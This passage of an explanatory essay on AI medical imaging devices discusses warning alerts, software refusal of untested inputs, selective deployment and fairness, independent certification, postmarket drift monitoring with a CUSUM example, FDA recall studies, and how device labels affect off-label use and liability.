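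Physicians might respond well at first and then learn that most of the warnings turn out not to matter, as they have with many drug alerts. This is particularly likely because one option is to treat the result with less confidence, which requires no action. A physician who takes the warning seriously may therefore do the same thing as one who ignores it.

The check would be safer if the software automatically sent every flagged scan to a radiologist, with a note that the tool had not assessed it, so that the emergency physician did not have to decide what to do. Google appears to have done something similar with DermAssist, a smartphone app for skin conditions, by referring questionable images to a human specialist before users saw a result. These referrals take specialists' time, so the hospital would still need to limit false alarms.

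### Software that refuses unsuitable inputs

Software can enforce some limits on a tool's use without analysing the image. A patient's age is in the record, and an image file usually identifies the scanner and the part of the body. If a manufacturer has not tested its tool on children, the software can refuse any scan of a patient under 18. Checking a date of birth almost never produces an error, whereas the detector built by Zamzmi and colleagues would have missed one child in seven.

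The manufacturer has to program the limit once for each version, and nobody in the hospital has to remember it. Refusal is a kind of hard stop, but it is less dangerous than one that blocks a drug, because a radiologist can still read the scan. The main risk is that clinicians mistake the missing result for a normal one. In the experiment described earlier, clinicians left more patients untreated when a system withheld doubtful advice. The software should therefore state that it has not assessed the scan, and the scan should not drop to the bottom of the queue.

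Software can refuse a case only when the limit is clear and recorded as data. It can recognise an unlisted scanner, but a person must judge whether a warning such as "use with caution in patients with unusual anatomy" applies. Strict limits also exclude patients for whom the tool might work. A hospital may find that the tool works well with its unlisted scanner, so the manufacturer needs a way to add equipment after a successful local test.

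Manufacturers may have little commercial reason to build in refusals, because each one makes the product look less useful. Regulators could require refusals for authorisation where the safety case depends on a clear limit. This would be easier to enforce than a duty on physicians to read the label, because a regulator can test the software with a scan it should refuse.

### Selective deployment

Excluding a group of patients from an algorithm's use raises a question of fairness as well as safety. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) considers what developers should do when an algorithm works well for most patients but badly for a group that was rare in its training data. Developers can delay it for everyone, release it for everyone, or release it only for the groups for whom it works.

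Their first example is a University of Cambridge algorithm that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The researchers used data from almost a million women. They left men out because about one man develops the disease for every 100 women, and biological differences make it hard to apply results from women to men.

Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the decision to use the algorithm only for women. They argue that men are no worse off than before the algorithm existed, whereas unreliable predictions could have led them to the wrong treatment. They also argue that withholding it from women until it worked for men would deny many people a large benefit for the sake of equality with a few.

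The second example, Google's DermAssist app, is harder. Melanoma is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients as in dark-skinned ones, who tend to be diagnosed later and to have worse outcomes. The app's algorithm was trained on 16,530 samples, of which 46 came from patients with the darkest skin type. Only one of the 4,146 validation samples came from this group, too few to estimate accuracy for it. Google later said that it had gathered more data before releasing the app.

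The right policy depends on how the app's errors affect patients. If the app raises too many false alarms in dark-skinned patients, some will worry needlessly, but others may see a specialist sooner and benefit overall. In that case, Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer the app to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group. If it would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, they see a strong argument for restricting it to light-skinned patients while researchers urgently collect more data.

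The drawback is that patients who already receive worse care may have to wait longest for a better tool. Past discrimination may be partly why the data are missing, because it has reduced some groups' access to healthcare and their trust in medical research. Vandersluis and Savulescu draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to worse-off people should count for more, but that a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh them. They would require developers to explain the exclusion openly and would give excluded patients easier access to human diagnosis.

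These conditions are essential because selective deployment can reward companies for neglecting the patients they exclude. A company could sell a version for the majority, promise to include everyone else later and never do so, making the unfairness permanent. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan on time.

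Selective deployment also requires someone to identify the excluded group reliably. A patient's sex is usually in the record, but skin tone often isn't, and many relevant differences do not follow familiar categories. Vandersluis and Savulescu consider unusual-input detectors for this purpose but doubt they are reliable enough. If no method of exclusion is workable, they favour delaying the algorithm for everyone. Choosing image by image may not avoid the fairness problem either. *Generalization*, an article on AI in patient care, points out that this could consistently exclude people from already marginalised groups.

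### Independent certification

Before hospitals buy a device, an outside laboratory could test it and publish the results for different patients and scanners. One good test would serve every hospital, including those too small to run their own, and buyers would only need to know whether the device had passed for equipment like theirs.

Paragon objects that certification would be expensive. The laboratory would need images from varied patients and many versions of each scanner, and specialists to establish the correct reading of each image. Poorer hospitals might struggle to pay their share. A certificate also describes the device on the day of the test, so updating the device could make the certificate out of date.

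The cost is a weaker objection than it seems, because otherwise hundreds of hospitals would repeat similar work or, more often, nobody would do it. Updates are a more serious problem. A laboratory could keep its images and rerun the test on each new version for far less than the first test cost. But manufacturers might learn to tune their products to those images unless the laboratory kept them secret and replaced some regularly.

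Certification also does not show whether a device will work on a particular patient, which is a fair criticism if certification is the only safeguard. But a hospital that knows a device misses 22 per cent of bleeds in patients over 80 can have a radiologist promptly read every scan from that age group, so no one has to judge each patient separately.

### Monitoring and recalls

Tests before sale will miss some failures, and a tool that worked when the hospital bought it may get worse. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), another Paragon paper, proposes two kinds of check for devices whose outputs may change and could cause meaningful harm. For some devices, the manufacturer's original test would be repeated periodically, and less often if the results stayed stable. For others, hospitals would use their health-record systems to collect information on errors and safety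 problems.

Repeating the original test would detect a change in the software, but not a hospital's new scanner or a shift towards older patients. Detecting those changes requires current data. Coleman and Pencina would allow further tests with hospitals' own data, and would combine results from hospitals that use the same device in a shared registry. This would help with the small-numbers problem, because 30 hospitals that each see ten bleeds a year could together assess a tool on 300 bleeds.

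Hospitals can also watch for changes in the images themselves. Zamzmi and colleagues used a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations from day to day. If *x* is the day's average score, *μ* the normal average and *k* a small allowance for chance, the running total for an upward change is:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − *μ* − *k*)

Suppose the normal average is 10, the standard deviation is 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 4. If a new scanner raises the daily score to 11, the total grows by 0.5 a day and the alarm sounds on the ninth day. A rule that flagged only scores more than three standard deviations from the average would never detect the change.

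In a simulation with 100 images a day, the share of images that were not chest X-rays rose from at most 1 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the method detected the rise on the first day. It can't identify the cause, and it raised some false alarms when the researchers used children's X-rays. But the alarm would go to a department that could investigate, and one alarm could cover thousands of patients, so this is a better use of unusual-input detection than a warning about every odd scan.

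#### What recalls reveal

If monitoring finds a serious fault, the manufacturer may recall the device to correct it or remove it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Some 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

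After adjustment, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for those with it.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern but with more uncertainty. Of 903 devices, 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. After adjustment, the estimated chance that a typical device with no reported problems would be recalled within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

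The unadjusted gap may partly reflect the type of product. Devices that combined software with hardware made up 29 of the 43 recalls, and some of those recalls may have been unrelated to AI. Both studies relied on public information, so some devices counted as unvalidated may have been tested in studies the manufacturer did not publish. The evidence supports asking for clinical testing before sale, but it does not show how many recalls such testing would prevent.

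Recalls are a late safeguard. In the study by Ren and colleagues, half of the recalled devices had been authorised for more than 15 months when they were recalled. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues examined, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall also depends on someone noticing the fault. Users notice at once when a device crashes, but they may never complain about one that misses slightly more bleeds on one make of scanner, because each missed bleed looks like an isolated mistake.

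Regulators also cannot do all of this themselves. According to Coleman and Pencina, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, but it has acknowledged that its authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to do much more of this work. A voluntary registry would depend on manufacturers and hospitals agreeing to share unflattering results. Fear of lawsuits might encourage them to find faults early, but it might also make them reluctant to record those faults.

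### What an unread label still does

A label has legal effects even if no clinician reads it. It states the device's intended use, which determines what the manufacturer has to prove to the FDA and what it may promote the device for. A manufacturer that wants to sell a tool for children as well as adults must support that broader claim. Programmers can also use the stated use to decide when the device should refuse a case, and a hospital committee can test whether the device works for that use.

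A label does not stop a physician from using a device for other purposes. Davis argues in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that the law does not deal adequately with such off-label use. Davis doubts that non-binding guidance is the right way to enforce limits, and proposes formal federal rules together with state and private regulation.

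The label can also affect who pays when a patient is injured. Under the US learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer that has disclosed a device's risks may escape some liability because a health professional decided that the device suited the patient. The rule can reward honest disclosure, but it might also let a manufacturer protect itself with a warning that it knows few physicians will read. The physician or hospital would then bear more of the blame, and the patient would be no safer.

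Coleman and Pencina argue that the rule would not protect the makers of complex AI systems whose workings are hard to explain, because the professional may be unable to assess the full risk. If courts accept this argument, a description of training data will be a weak legal defence, because the physician must still guess how the device will perform. Manufacturers would have a stronger financial reason to test their devices on more kinds of patient and to build the limits into the software. If courts reject it, manufacturers could find it cheaper to add another paragraph to the label.
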